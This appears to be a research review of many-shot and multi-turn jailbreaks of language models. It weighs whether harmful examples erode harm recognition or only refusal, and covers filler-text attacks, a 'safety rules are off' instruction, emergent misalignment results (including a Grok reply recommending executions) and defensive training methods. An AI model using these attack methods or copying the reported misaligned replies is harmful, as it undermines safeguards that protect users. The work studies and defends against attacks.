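Zhang and colleagues collected hidden states from Qwen3-VL-8B's replies after different mixes of examples. Two clusters described these states better than one, three or four, by a measure that penalises extra clusters. The researchers take this as support for their theory that the model switches between a safe mode and a harmful mode. But refusals and harmful answers are very different texts, so their hidden states would probably form two clusters whether or not the model recognised the harm.

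*TrajGuard* (2026) tracks hidden states token by token in three models under jailbreak attacks. At the end of the prompt, these states often overlap with those of harmless prompts, but they drift into the harmful region as the model writes. The paper presents the overlap as confirmation that the attacks hide their intent. That inference has the same weakness as Chen's, because researchers can confuse refusal with harmfulness at the end of the prompt. The later drift resembles the return of the harm signal that Chua and colleagues saw, and it may likewise reflect the harmful text the model has just written.

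Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied *Crescendo*, an attack that leads up to a harmful request through a series of innocent-looking questions. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, they took five successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model could see. The more turns they included, the fewer of the reply's tokens a probe classified as harmful. They acknowledge that the probe may be responding to some other difference between these conversations and its training data. The result also may not carry over to many-shot prompts, because the earlier turns in *Crescendo* look harmless while many-shot examples are openly harmful.

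### Harmful text to read or behaviour to continue

Harmful examples might change what a model judges harmful simply because reading a lot of harmful text loosens its standards. Experiments on behaviour can test this explanation. If it is right, it shouldn't matter much whether the text appears as the assistant's earlier answers or as documents the model has to consult.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, found that how harmful content is presented matters a great deal. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. In their main experiment, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions on many subjects. One version presented the advice as answers to users' questions, in a pattern the model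 had to continue, and the other presented the same words as excerpts from documents.

For financial advice, the share of misaligned replies was 30.0 percentage points higher with the answers than with the documents. For sports, it was 31.6 points higher. With the documents, the share stayed below 1%. The gap persisted when Liu and colleagues removed every question related to money, danger, medicine or crime. On the 35 questions left, 28.6% of replies were misaligned when the financial advice was given as answers, and 1.1% when it was given as documents.

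They then changed the presentation step by step to find out what made the difference. These are the results for financial advice:

| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 68.0% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Log of an assistant's answers, with the same instruction | 52.3% |

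Arranging the advice as questions and answers had no effect when the pairs were labelled as bad examples or as other people's cases. The instruction had no effect when the documents contained safe advice of the same length. So the effect required both harmful content and a reason for the model to treat it as behaviour to continue.

This counts against the simple version, in which exposure to harmful text is enough. It fits better with the view that the model adopts a role, and a direct description of a misaligned persona worked about as well as documents with the instruction. The model's judgement could still change in a subtler way. Unlike a document, an assistant's answers show what that assistant treats as acceptable, so the model could pick up a looser standard from the answers alone. Liu and colleagues also point out that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same results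 in the experiments where they told the model to continue.

These findings apply only partly to many-shot jailbreaking. The test questions were ordinary and contained no harmful request to recognise, so the bad behaviour was entirely in the reply, as in Anthropic's insult experiments. The effect also depended heavily on the model, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. With two to eight examples of financial advice, about 40% of Gemini's replies were misaligned, but with 64 examples only 7.8% were, because the model refused more often in longer prompts. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this comparison, so the decline may have other causes, but it is the opposite of what happens in many-shot jailbreaking.

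Grok 4.1 was far more likely to give misaligned replies when the harmful text appeared to be something the assistant itself had said, while the apparent source made much less difference for Gemini. Liu and colleagues put the financial advice either in the assistant's earlier turns or in a software tool's output, and told the model to continue the pattern. Grok gave misaligned replies 35.2% of the time when the advice was in the assistant's turns and 1.0% when it was in the tool's output. For Gemini, the figures were 52.4% and 44.8%.

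They also found a direction in the hidden states of an open model, gpt-oss-20B, that clearly tracked the combination of harmful content and the instruction to continue it, including on new prompts and a different topic. But subtracting this direction lowered the rate of misaligned replies only from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, and subtracting random directions had about the same effect. A hidden state can therefore move consistently along a direction as the context changes without that movement causing the behaviour. The same could be true of the drift Chen and colleagues describe, since they report no steering test of it.

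### Asking the model about the request

A model's written reasoning might show more directly how it judges a request. If the reasoning mentions the danger and the model follows the examples anyway, that would suggest it still recognises harm. If the reasoning argues that the request is fine, that would suggest its judgement has changed, although the model might also be making up a justification for what it was about to do. Liu and colleagues cite work by Afonin and colleagues that explains emergent misalignment from examples as a conflict between safety and following the context. Such a conflict would require the safety consideration to survive in some form, but the evidence Liu and colleagues cite for it is only behavioural, namely that telling a model to prioritise the context makes the misalignment stronger.

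In one pair of replies from the study by Liu and colleagues, Grok wrote that it had to decline to continue the pattern when the harmful text came from a tool. When the same text appeared in its own earlier turns, Grok continued the pattern and recommended immediate execution for all criminals. The first reply shows that Grok could recognise the pattern, but the second doesn't show whether it still did.

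Asking the model whether a request is harmful would help, but the reply inversion task that Zhao and colleagues designed needs changes to work in a many-shot prompt. In that task, "Certainly" means that a request could cause harm. A long run of compliant answers may make the model more likely to open any reply with "Certainly", so it could appear to recognise harm better as the attack gets stronger. If a second question asked whether the request is safe, the same bias would make the model appear worse at recognising harm. A model that still recognises harm should answer both questions correctly for both harmful and harmless requests.

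The model could still give a false verdict because it is playing a misbehaving assistant. Researchers could instead ask it how a content moderator would classify the request. A character willing to help with anything has no particular reason to answer that question incorrectly, though a character who lies would have one.

### An experiment that could decide

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that properly measures harm recognition under many-shot prompts, but most of what one would need already exists. Chua and colleagues have computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at the appropriate tokens in the same two models that Chen's group used. The experiment would still need to measure activations along both directions with the examples in the prompt and add the missing comparisons.

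The requests should come in matched harmful and harmless pairs, like those in the roleplay study by Chowdhury and colleagues. Each request would follow 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 examples. In one condition, the examples would show harmful requests that the assistant answers. In another, they would show harmless requests with answers of the same length and format. For each number of examples *n* and each kind of example *c*, the quantity of interest is the gap

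*G*(*n*, *c*) = mean harmfulness score of harmful requests − mean harmfulness score of harmless requests

with both scores read at the last instruction token. The loss of recognition due to harmful examples is then

*G*(*n*, harmless examples) − *G*(*n*, harmful examples)

This calculation removes any shift that affects all requests equally, and any narrowing of the gap caused by the prompt's length or format. The invented scores below show why both kinds of request are needed.

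| | No examples | 64 harmless examples | 64 harmful examples, recognition intact | 64 harmful examples, recognition weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 4 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Harmless request | −4 | −7 | −11 | −5 |
| Gap | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The harmful request falls from 4 to −3 in both of the last two columns, and on a map like Chen's it would cross to the harmless side. But the loss is 0 in one column and 6 in the other, and we can see that difference only by looking at the harmless request as well.

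Average scores can mislead if individual scores become more scattered as the prompt grows. A gap of 8 between the averages separates two groups well when scores within each group vary by 2, and poorly when they vary by 20. So the analysis should also report how often a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, using both the original harmfulness direction and a new one fitted to other requests that follow the same examples. If the gap closes along the original direction but not along the new one, the information about harmfulness has survived in a different form, and the parts of the model that produce refusals may no longer respond to it.

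The same runs would also provide the refusal reading at the post-instruction token. If that reading falls while the harmfulness gap persists, the examples are suppressing only refusal. If both fall, the order in which they fall may help explain why the attack works. For example, if refusal collapses by 16 examples but the harmfulness gap only begins to close at 128, a failure to recognize harm could hardly explain why the attack succeeds at 16, though it might contribute with more examples.

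A further check would compare the requests that the model answers with those it refuses after the same examples, using enough examples that it answers about half of the harmful requests. If the model complies because it no longer recognizes harm, the answered requests should have clearly lower harmfulness scores. If the scores are about the same, something else determines whether the model answers. Some requests are more harmful than others before any examples are added, so the comparison should use the change in each request's score, not just its final value.

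If steering with the harmfulness direction restored refusals on a many-shot prompt, that would not prove the examples had removed the harm signal. Kwon restored many refusals in the same way under forced openings, where the model's reading of the request could not have changed. A strong artificial signal can overcome the effect of the context even when the natural signal is still present.

The model's verdicts would help resolve cases that the internal readings leave unclear. If the gap stays open and the verdicts stay correct while the model complies, there is strong evidence that the model still recognizes harm. If the gap closes along every direction that the researchers try and the verdicts also go wrong, the examples have probably changed what the model judges harmful. Correct verdicts with a closed gap would suggest that the probe missed the information, since the model must still have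 it somewhere. An open gap with wrong verdicts is the hardest to interpret, because the model could be answering in character or failing to use the information in its hidden states.

The experiment should also include the mismatched topics that Anthropic tried on Claude 2.0, where examples about discrimination did not lead the model to answer requests about deception. Zhao and colleagues report in their LessWrong post that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Anthropic's result is therefore a slight hint that the examples do more than weaken a refusal signal common to all topics. Harmfulness readings would test whether any change in what the model recognises as harmful spreads to the same topics as the change in its behaviour.

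## Contexts filled with harmless or meaningless text

A many-shot prompt is long as well as harmful, and its length alone might make a model refuse less. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, essays and nonsense. On Meta's Llama models, the replacements often worked at least as well as harmful examples.

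### Success without harmful examples

Kim's group tested Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion parameters with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They selected 50 clearly harmful requests, leaving out any that models had answered without examples. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies and ran each test five times, with the examples in different random orders.

To separate the number of examples from the length of the prompt, Kim and colleagues built three sets of harmful examples, with about 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens per example. Filling 128,000 tokens took 2,048, 512 and 128 examples respectively, and the attack then succeeded on Llama-3.1-70B 80%, 85% and 88% of the time. With 128 examples from each set, it succeeded 68%, 4% and 88% of the time. They conclude that length matters more than the number of examples, which fits the results for the longest prompts well but not those for shorter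 ones. At about 8,000 tokens, the success rates were 68%, 2% and 6%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack never succeeded with any of the three sets at 128,000 tokens.

They then changed what filled the prompt. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-70B, which answered about 3% of the requests with no filling at all:

| Filling | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
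| Harmful questions and answers | 4% | 2% | 4% | 85% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 90% | 45% | 1% | 33% |
| Nonsense questions and answers | 61% | 47% | 0% | 76% |
| Essays | 21% | 91% | 47% | 15% |
| Nonsense prose | 47% | 56% | 28% | 95% |

Every kind of text used to fill the context led to successful jailbreaks at some length, so harmful examples aren't necessary in this setting. But length alone can't fully explain the results, since the success rate at 128,000 tokens ranges from 15% to 95% depending on the text.

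The surprisingly low rates for harmful examples in the shorter prompts may occur because the model detects the harmful text and becomes more cautious, which would mean that it still recognises harm in the examples. Training may explain this, because Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no chat training, harmful examples instead worked better than harmless ones.

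Filler worked less well on other models. At full length, Qwen2.5-7B answered 87% of the requests after harmful examples and 71% after harmless ones, but only 10% after nonsense questions and answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 31% after 512 varied harmful examples and 3% after one harmless example repeated 512 times.

Individual figures are also uncertain. With 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Reordering the examples doesn't show how much the results depend on which examples the group chose. In a related test with a single harmful example, apparently a different one in each run, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-70B averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

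### The malicious instruction

All these comparisons of fillings used prompts that opened with a malicious instruction. It claimed that the model's safety rules were switched off and told it to treat every request as legitimate. The group also tried a benign instruction and a more explicit jailbreak, but reported those results only for harmful examples. For Llama-3.1-70B, the success rates were:

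| Harmful examples | Benign instruction | "Rules are off" instruction | Explicit jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 44% | 91% |
| 8 | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| 32 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 128 | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| 512 | 78% | 88% | 78% |

(For the middle column at 512 examples, the paper gives 88% in one table and 85% in another.)

Kim and colleagues report that the attack's success rises, falls and then rebounds as the prompt grows. The early rise appears only with the malicious instructions, and the choice of instruction hardly matters by 32 examples. The early success therefore probably comes mostly from the instruction, which has less effect as more text separates it from the request. In short prompts, the harmless filler may only have helped a jailbreak that was already close to working.

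The rebound at full length occurs with all three instructions, so the examples or the length must mostly cause it. Nonsense might also succeed at full length without a malicious instruction, but the group reported no such test. The rebound does not occur in every model. With the benign instruction and 512 harmful examples, Qwen2.5-7B complied 92% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 22%, while Qwen2.5-72B and the two smaller Llama models stayed below 5%.

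### What success with filler implies

Nonsense text contains no information about which requests are harmful, so a model that complies after reading it need not have learned a looser standard of harm. Refusal may instead become less reliable in long prompts, whatever they contain. Kim and colleagues infer that models learn a general tendency to respond from many-shot prompts, rather than harmful patterns in particular.

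Even if nonsense text leads a model to comply, harmful examples may still have an effect of their own, because the two could lead to compliance for different reasons. The filler prompts in this study also weren't entirely free of cues about harm, since the opening instruction described every request as legitimate.

Length also can't explain attacks that work in short prompts. Wei and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to get Vicuna-7B to answer most requests. If very long prompts also weaken refusal, that would be in addition to the effect of the examples.

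### Why other studies found something different

Anthropic found a smooth power law, while Kim's group found success rates that rise, fall and rise again. The choice of measure explains part of the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, Kim's group saw the negative log-likelihood of harmful replies fall steadily while the attack success rate stayed near zero. But Anthropic's success rates on Claude 2.0 also climbed steadily, so the measure can't explain the whole difference. The malicious instruction probably explains more, since the early peak disappears without it.

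The two groups also got different results when they varied the topic of the examples. Examples about discrimination alone didn't get Claude 2.0 to answer requests about deception, whereas Kim and colleagues found that single-topic examples worked about as well as mixed ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples matters, because they used public datasets and Anthropic generated new examples. But the results don't directly contradict each other, because Anthropic tested requests on one topic with examples that excluded it, while Kim's group used the same 50 requests for every example topic.

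Kim's results conflict most sharply with those of Dai and Patel, who found that harmless examples make Llama-3.1-8B less likely to answer harmful requests. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, the model complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. In Kim's experiments, one to eight harmless examples raised the attack success rate on the same model from 2% to 14–22%.

The choice of requests could account for much of this difference. Llama-3.1-8B answered 34% of Dai and Patel's requests without any examples, so compliance could fall considerably. Kim's group had removed requests that models answered, so success started near zero and could hardly fall. Dai and Patel also describe no malicious instruction, and they presented the examples as real chat turns, while Kim's group marked the speakers with plain text labels. Like Dai and Patel, Zhang's group found that harmless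 examples slightly reduce success, though in much shorter prompts.

Two further tests by Dai and Patel suggest that content matters as well as length. In the first, they rearranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples without changing the total amount of text. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, next to the request. The gap between the arrangements with the highest and lowest compliance was about 35 percentage points on Gemma-4-31B, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo-3.1-32B.

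The second test used harmless examples made by rewriting the harmful questions while keeping their sentence structure. On those three models, compliance still rose with the share of harmful examples. The models must therefore respond to some difference between harmful and harmless examples other than sentence structure, but they could do so and still fail to recognise harm in the final request.

### Refusal in long prompts without a jailbreak

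A fairer test of length would add harmless text to an ordinary harmful request, without telling the model to ignore the rules. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) did this with agents that use software tools. It added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, including random tokens, fiction and Wikipedia articles, to harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark.

Padding the prompt with random tokens changed refusal rates in different directions. GPT-4.1-nano went from refusing about 5% of harmful tasks to about 40%, while GPT-5 refused most of them throughout. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding. For 200,000 tokens, the paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10%, but its results section gives about half the rate without padding. Long prompts therefore don't weaken refusal in general, although they may in some models.

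Even Grok's decline doesn't show that it became more willing to help. At 200,000 tokens, its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero, and a model that can no longer do the tasks may neither refuse nor comply. In these tests, Hadeliya and colleagues also placed the padding after the task, whereas many-shot examples come before the request. Performance declined more slowly when they put the padding before the task.

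A similar breakdown could affect Kim's results at 128,000 tokens, close to the longest prompts the models support. The group did not report testing whether the models could still answer harmless questions at that length. Their judge's instructions focused on whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a confused reply that began by agreeing might have counted as a success. They checked the judge on 500 samples from existing datasets, not on replies to very long prompts.

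### Recognition in long prompts

Long harmless text might also make harm harder to recognise. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in Wikipedia text and tested whether 15 guard models caught them. Guard models label text as safe or unsafe, so their labels measure recognition without refusal. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of harmful passages they caught fell from 76% to 25%.

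Most of the decline in detection came from diluting the harmful passage with other text. When the researchers filled the same length with copies of the harmful passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. In six models examined more closely, attention to the harmful passage dropped by a factor of three to five as the surrounding text grew. Detection rose from 48% to 70% when these models could see only the harmful passage, and fell to 24% when they could see only an equal amount of random surrounding text.

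Harmless filler can make a model comply with a harmful request by hiding the harm, without teaching the model anything about what is acceptable. Harmful examples are less likely to hide the harm if the model judges the prompt as a whole, because they add evidence of it. They could still draw attention away from the final request if the model judges that request separately.

Chat models have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked three small models to list the harmful sentences in prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. As the researchers added harmless sentences, the models found a smaller share of the harmful ones. Some of this drop may have occurred because the models over-flagged less. Judging one sentence at a time, Llama-3-8B marked 37% of a set of online comments as toxic when only 11% were. With many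 sentences in the prompt, the share it flagged was closer to the true share. The models also had to keep track of sentence numbers, which they can get wrong even when they recognise the harm.

Stronger models may not have this problem. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini models classify the cyberattack requests from their probe tests, alone and buried in code. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of the requests when they appeared alone and 6.1% when they were buried in code. The smaller Flash Lite missed 11.4% alone and 55.4% in code.

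The same study suggests that a signal of harm survives in the hidden states. Unlike the averaging probe described earlier, a probe that used the highest scores missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, even though it was trained without any long prompts. Some of these attacks put the request before the code, so the code couldn't change the request's hidden states. Even if only a third of the attacks had put the request at the end, the probe would have missed at most about 5% of that third. The researchers did not measure whether Gemini refused the requests, so the result doesn't show how refusal and recognition compare on the same prompts.

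*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) comes closest to measuring both the harmfulness and refusal signals. In multi-turn attacks, directions taken from the instruction tokens generally separated the harmful and harmless classes better than directions taken after the instruction, where hidden states reflect refusal. This suggests that the harmfulness signal is more stable. But the earlier turns are part of the attack, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison for long harmless prompts.

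## Training models to resist the attack

Developers can train a model on many-shot attacks so that it learns to refuse despite the harmful examples. If the examples stop the model from refusing but not from recognising harm, it has to learn to refuse requests it already judges harmful. If they also stop it from recognising harm, it has to learn to recognise harm despite the examples or to refuse without recognising it.

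Anthropic found that training a model to resist the attack only increases the number of shots the attack needs. Ackerman and Panickssery found that such training nearly stops the attack at the lengths they could test.

### A higher intercept but the same exponent

Anthropic first tested ordinary safety training, which didn't target the attack, by fitting the power law at several stages of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, so harmful replies started out less likely, but the exponent didn't fall, so further shots made harmful replies more likely as fast as before.

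Reinforcement learning can also make a model more confident in general, which might lower the probability it gives to harmful replies without making it safer. To check this, the researchers rescaled Claude 2.0's probabilities to be less extreme. Even the best setting lowered the intercept only slightly compared with its rise during training, so the added confidence explains little of that rise.

They then trained models on the attack. For supervised training, they used prompts with 1 to 10 shots, in which the example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless. In every case, they trained the model to give a good final reply. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to 10 shots, and a second model penalised harmful replies. Raising the share of attacks to as much as half of all training prompts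 made no qualitative difference.

As before, the intercept rose and the exponent stayed about the same. The floor *K* also changed little. The tests of the supervised models went up to 30 shots. According to the fitted law, an attacker could still overcome the training with a long enough prompt.

A higher intercept can still protect a model well if the exponent is small. If α is 0.1 and *K* is zero, an attacker needs 2.6 times as many shots when the intercept rises by 10%, and about 1,000 times as many when it doubles. Anthropic accepts that raising the intercept might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but points out that combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower it again.

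This result fits the Bayesian account, in which safety training changes the prior odds but not the evidence that each shot provides. But the researchers measured the effect of the targeted training by the likelihood the models assigned to harmful replies, not by what the models wrote. That likelihood also depends on how well a model has picked up the style of the replies. A model could therefore refuse every request at 30 shots while its exponent stayed the same.

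### Training that flattens the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Their attacks were longer than Anthropic's, with 8 to 49 shots for harmful requests and 8 to 65 for insults. Each ended with a correct reply, either a refusal or a polite answer. They computed the training loss only on that final reply, so the model wasn't trained to produce the bad replies before it. They also included ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks to preserve the model's other abilities.

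They combined this with a second defence, in which the company hosting the model removes role tags (the chat template's speaker labels) from user text. An attacker then has to mark the speakers in the invented dialogue with made-up labels. Half of the attacks in the training data used made-up labels, and the other half used the real tags.

The table gives the slope of the logarithm of the average negative log-likelihood per token. The reported values are consistent with a slope measured per doubling of the number of shots. A negative slope means that more shots make the bad reply more likely. The second and third sets of harmful requests came from sources that the training didn't use.

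| Test set | Original model, tags removed | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second set | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third set | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Removing the tags flattened the original model's slope on all three sets of harmful requests but not on insults, where the slope was −0.013 with or without the real tags. Fine-tuning flattened every slope further, and on three of the four sets extra shots no longer made the bad reply more likely.

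Ackerman and Panickssery also had two language models judge the replies to their longest attacks, which had 28 shots for the third set and 48 for the others. These are the shares of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate:

| Test set | Original model | Original model, tags removed | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
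| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

GPT-4 Turbo gave similar verdicts, except that it accepted 46% of the original model's replies to insult prompts without tags. Removing the tags was enough to stop nearly all harmful-request attacks at this length, but only fine-tuning worked against insults.

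In the two tables, the slope is also a poor guide to behaviour at a fixed length. On the first set of harmful requests, the original model without tags had a steeper slope than the fine-tuned model, yet both gave appropriate replies almost every time. On insults, removing the tags left the slope unchanged but raised the share of appropriate replies from 4% to 27%.

Fine-tuning had few side effects. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that look harmful, and it refused truly harmful ones at least as often. It also did as well as the original on a parity task, in which it had to learn from up to 64 examples to replace ones and zeros with "odd" and "even". This is encouraging, because Anthropic had worried that a defence against many-shot attacks might damage useful in-context learning. But one simple task can't rule out losses elsewhere, especially since the training data included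 number sequences. In side-by-side comparisons, the judges also preferred the original model's replies in ordinary conversations.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slopes to the training examples with made-up labels. They say the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set without these examples. They also suspect that removing tags worked so well partly because Llama-3.1-8B is a weak model that can't follow unfamiliar labels. Anthropic's results support this. Changing the labels, if anything, made the attack on Claude 2.0 more effective, and the model's hidden states matched made-up labels to the right speakers within a few exchanges. Removing tags may therefore protect stronger models less.

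The length of the training attacks may matter too. Anthropic trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery tested on no more than 48 shots, after training on attacks at least that long, so their results show that training works at the lengths it covers, but not that it works on longer prompts. Length probably doesn't explain all of the difference in results, though. If Anthropic's power law holds across the full range it tested, training left the exponent unchanged even below 10 shots, the lengths it covered.

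The starting models also differed, because Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. So there are at least four possible explanations for the disagreement, and no experiment has separated them.

On the first set of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model's slope was still negative, so the attack might succeed with more shots. Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, which was too short to test this. But Kim's group ran Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so it should be possible to test the projection.

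### What the fine-tuned model can still tell apart

The fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that resemble them, so it must be able to distinguish the two. This fits the view that the model still recognizes harm during the attack and that training only restores the link between recognition and refusal. The training was also fairly light, with one pass through the data at a low learning rate, yet it worked on harmful requests from new sources. The model is unlikely to have learned what counts as harmful from so little training.

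But the model didn't need to learn that from scratch. Even before fine-tuning, it replied appropriately to at least 95% of harmful requests when the prompt contained no examples, as judged by Claude. It is unclear whether it still recognised the harm after 48 shots. If it didn't, fine-tuning could have taught it to apply its existing knowledge of harm in that context.

The model could also have learned simply to refuse whenever it sees a run of answered harmful requests, without considering the last request. In the training data, such a run was always followed by another harmful request and a refusal. The over-refusal test can't detect this because it presented each request alone. A better test would put a harmless question after 48 harmful examples and check whether the model answers it.

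Anthropic's supervised data discouraged this shortcut because it included prompts with harmful examples followed by a harmless final question and a good answer. A model trained on that data had to take the final question into account. If the shortcut explains part of Llama's improvement, it might also help explain why that improvement was larger than Anthropic's, though this is speculative.

Running the matched-pairs experiment described earlier on the model before and after fine-tuning would help show what the training changed. If the gap between harmful and harmless requests was already wide before fine-tuning, recognition had survived the attack and the training mainly restored refusal. If the gap was narrow before and wide after, the training had rebuilt recognition in that context. If it stayed narrow but the model refused, the model was probably relying on something else, such as the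 run of harmful examples. Chen and colleagues measured their drift in the same Llama model, so repeating their analysis on the fine-tuned version would be a start, although their readings may mix harmfulness with refusal.

Recognising harmful requests can't fully explain how the attack and the training work. In the insult tests, the final question is harmless, yet the attack worked even better than it did with harmful requests, and the same training stopped it.

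Because Ackerman and Panickssery trained on insults and harmful requests together, their results don't show whether the two kinds of attack share a mechanism. Training on insults alone and testing on harmful requests would tell us more. If the model went back to refusing harmful requests, that would suggest much of the attack works by getting the model to continue the assistant's earlier behaviour, whatever the request. If it didn't, the two kinds of attack would probably need different fixes.

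### Does the model confuse who is speaking?

A model might follow the examples because it treats the invented replies as its own. If so, removing the role tags should help it resist the attack, and it did, even though the harmful text stayed in the prompt. This is further evidence that exposure to harmful text isn't enough to make a model comply. But if Llama couldn't follow the made-up labels, it may have missed the pattern regardless of who seemed to be speaking.

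Ackerman and Panickssery tested the idea more directly by trying to steer the model to treat the invented replies as text from the user. They computed vectors meant to represent the difference between the user and the assistant, and used a "self-recognition" vector from earlier work on whether a model recognises its own writing. At the many layers and strengths they tried, the vectors either had too little effect on the attack or also disrupted normal in-context processing.

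They then fine-tuned the model with the vectors in place so that it could learn what the vectors meant. They also tried random vectors and vectors learned during training. None of these reliably did better than fine-tuning alone. In one preliminary task, the model learned to pick out every token marked as the assistant's, but this skill didn't carry over to refusing many-shot requests.

These failures are some evidence against the idea that the attack works because the model confuses who is speaking. A model that can tell which text belongs to the assistant may still continue the pattern. But the evidence is weak because the vectors may not have captured what the model normally uses to track speakers. The model could have learned to read an artificial marker for one task without connecting it to how it usually identifies who wrote what.

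In another experiment, however, Ackerman and Panickssery also computed the training loss on the invented assistant's bad replies, hoping to help the model distinguish real speakers from fake ones. This made the slopes much flatter, but they decided not to pursue the method because it might teach the model the bad behaviour. The result is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't show that the model improved because it could better distinguish the speakers.

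### Training for consistency

A newer approach uses the model's own good behaviour as the training target. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) started with harmful requests that a model refuses on their own but answers inside a jailbreak. They trained the model to respond to the jailbroken version as it would to the plain one. They also used this method against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

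In one version of the method, the model learns to give the same reply to both prompts. This cut the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one benchmark. But the model also answered fewer harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, with the share falling from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals.

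The other version trains the hidden states instead of the reply. It minimises

*L* = average of ‖ *h*(request inside the jailbreak) − *h*₀(request alone) ‖²

where *h* is a hidden state of the model in training and *h*₀ is the corresponding hidden state from before training. The average covers all layers and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. This version did less to stop jailbreaks, lowering success on the same benchmark only to 52.2%, but the model still answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts.

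If jailbreaks worked only by changing how the model processes the request, making the hidden states for the two prompts match should stop them. The weaker result is slight evidence against this, but the training may not have made the states match closely enough. Irpan and colleagues also found, in sycophancy experiments on a small Gemma model, that training on replies improved behaviour while the hidden states for the two prompts moved further apart. So a model can behave correctly again without processing the prompt as it did before. If training restored refusals under many-shot jailbreaking, that wouldn't prove that harm recognition had changed back.

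Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed how the model learns from its replies. The model writes its own reply to the jailbroken prompt, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain request scores each token. The training reduces

δ = log *P*(token | jailbroken prompt) − log *P*₀(token | plain request)

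averaged over the reply, where *P*₀ is the frozen copy's probability. Tokens that the copy finds unlikely, such as the start of a harmful answer, therefore become less likely. The table shows how often another model, trained to find new jailbreaks for each target, succeeded.

| Model | No added training | Training on fixed replies | Training on the model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
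| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The training made the model much safer, but it also reduced capability by more than "minimal capability degradation" suggests. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 80.8% to 59.2% on a mathematics test. Training on fixed replies lowered the science score even more, to 16.7%.

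Neither study reports a test on many-shot prompts. Irpan and colleagues describe jailbreaks such as roleplay, text added before or after the request, and harmful requests hidden in long lists of harmless ones. Han and colleagues used only roleplay and fictional scenarios.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers gave a Gemma model up to 32 harmless biographical facts about a person or character, presented as questions and answers. With 32 facts about a villain or dictator, the model took on that identity 93% of the time, and its average safety score on questions about power fell from 100 to 11. They then used facts about Hitler alone to train the model to answer as it would without such facts. Afterwards it adopted none of the 44 identities they tested, and its safety score was 100 with each. Training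 on facts about Gandhi worked equally well.

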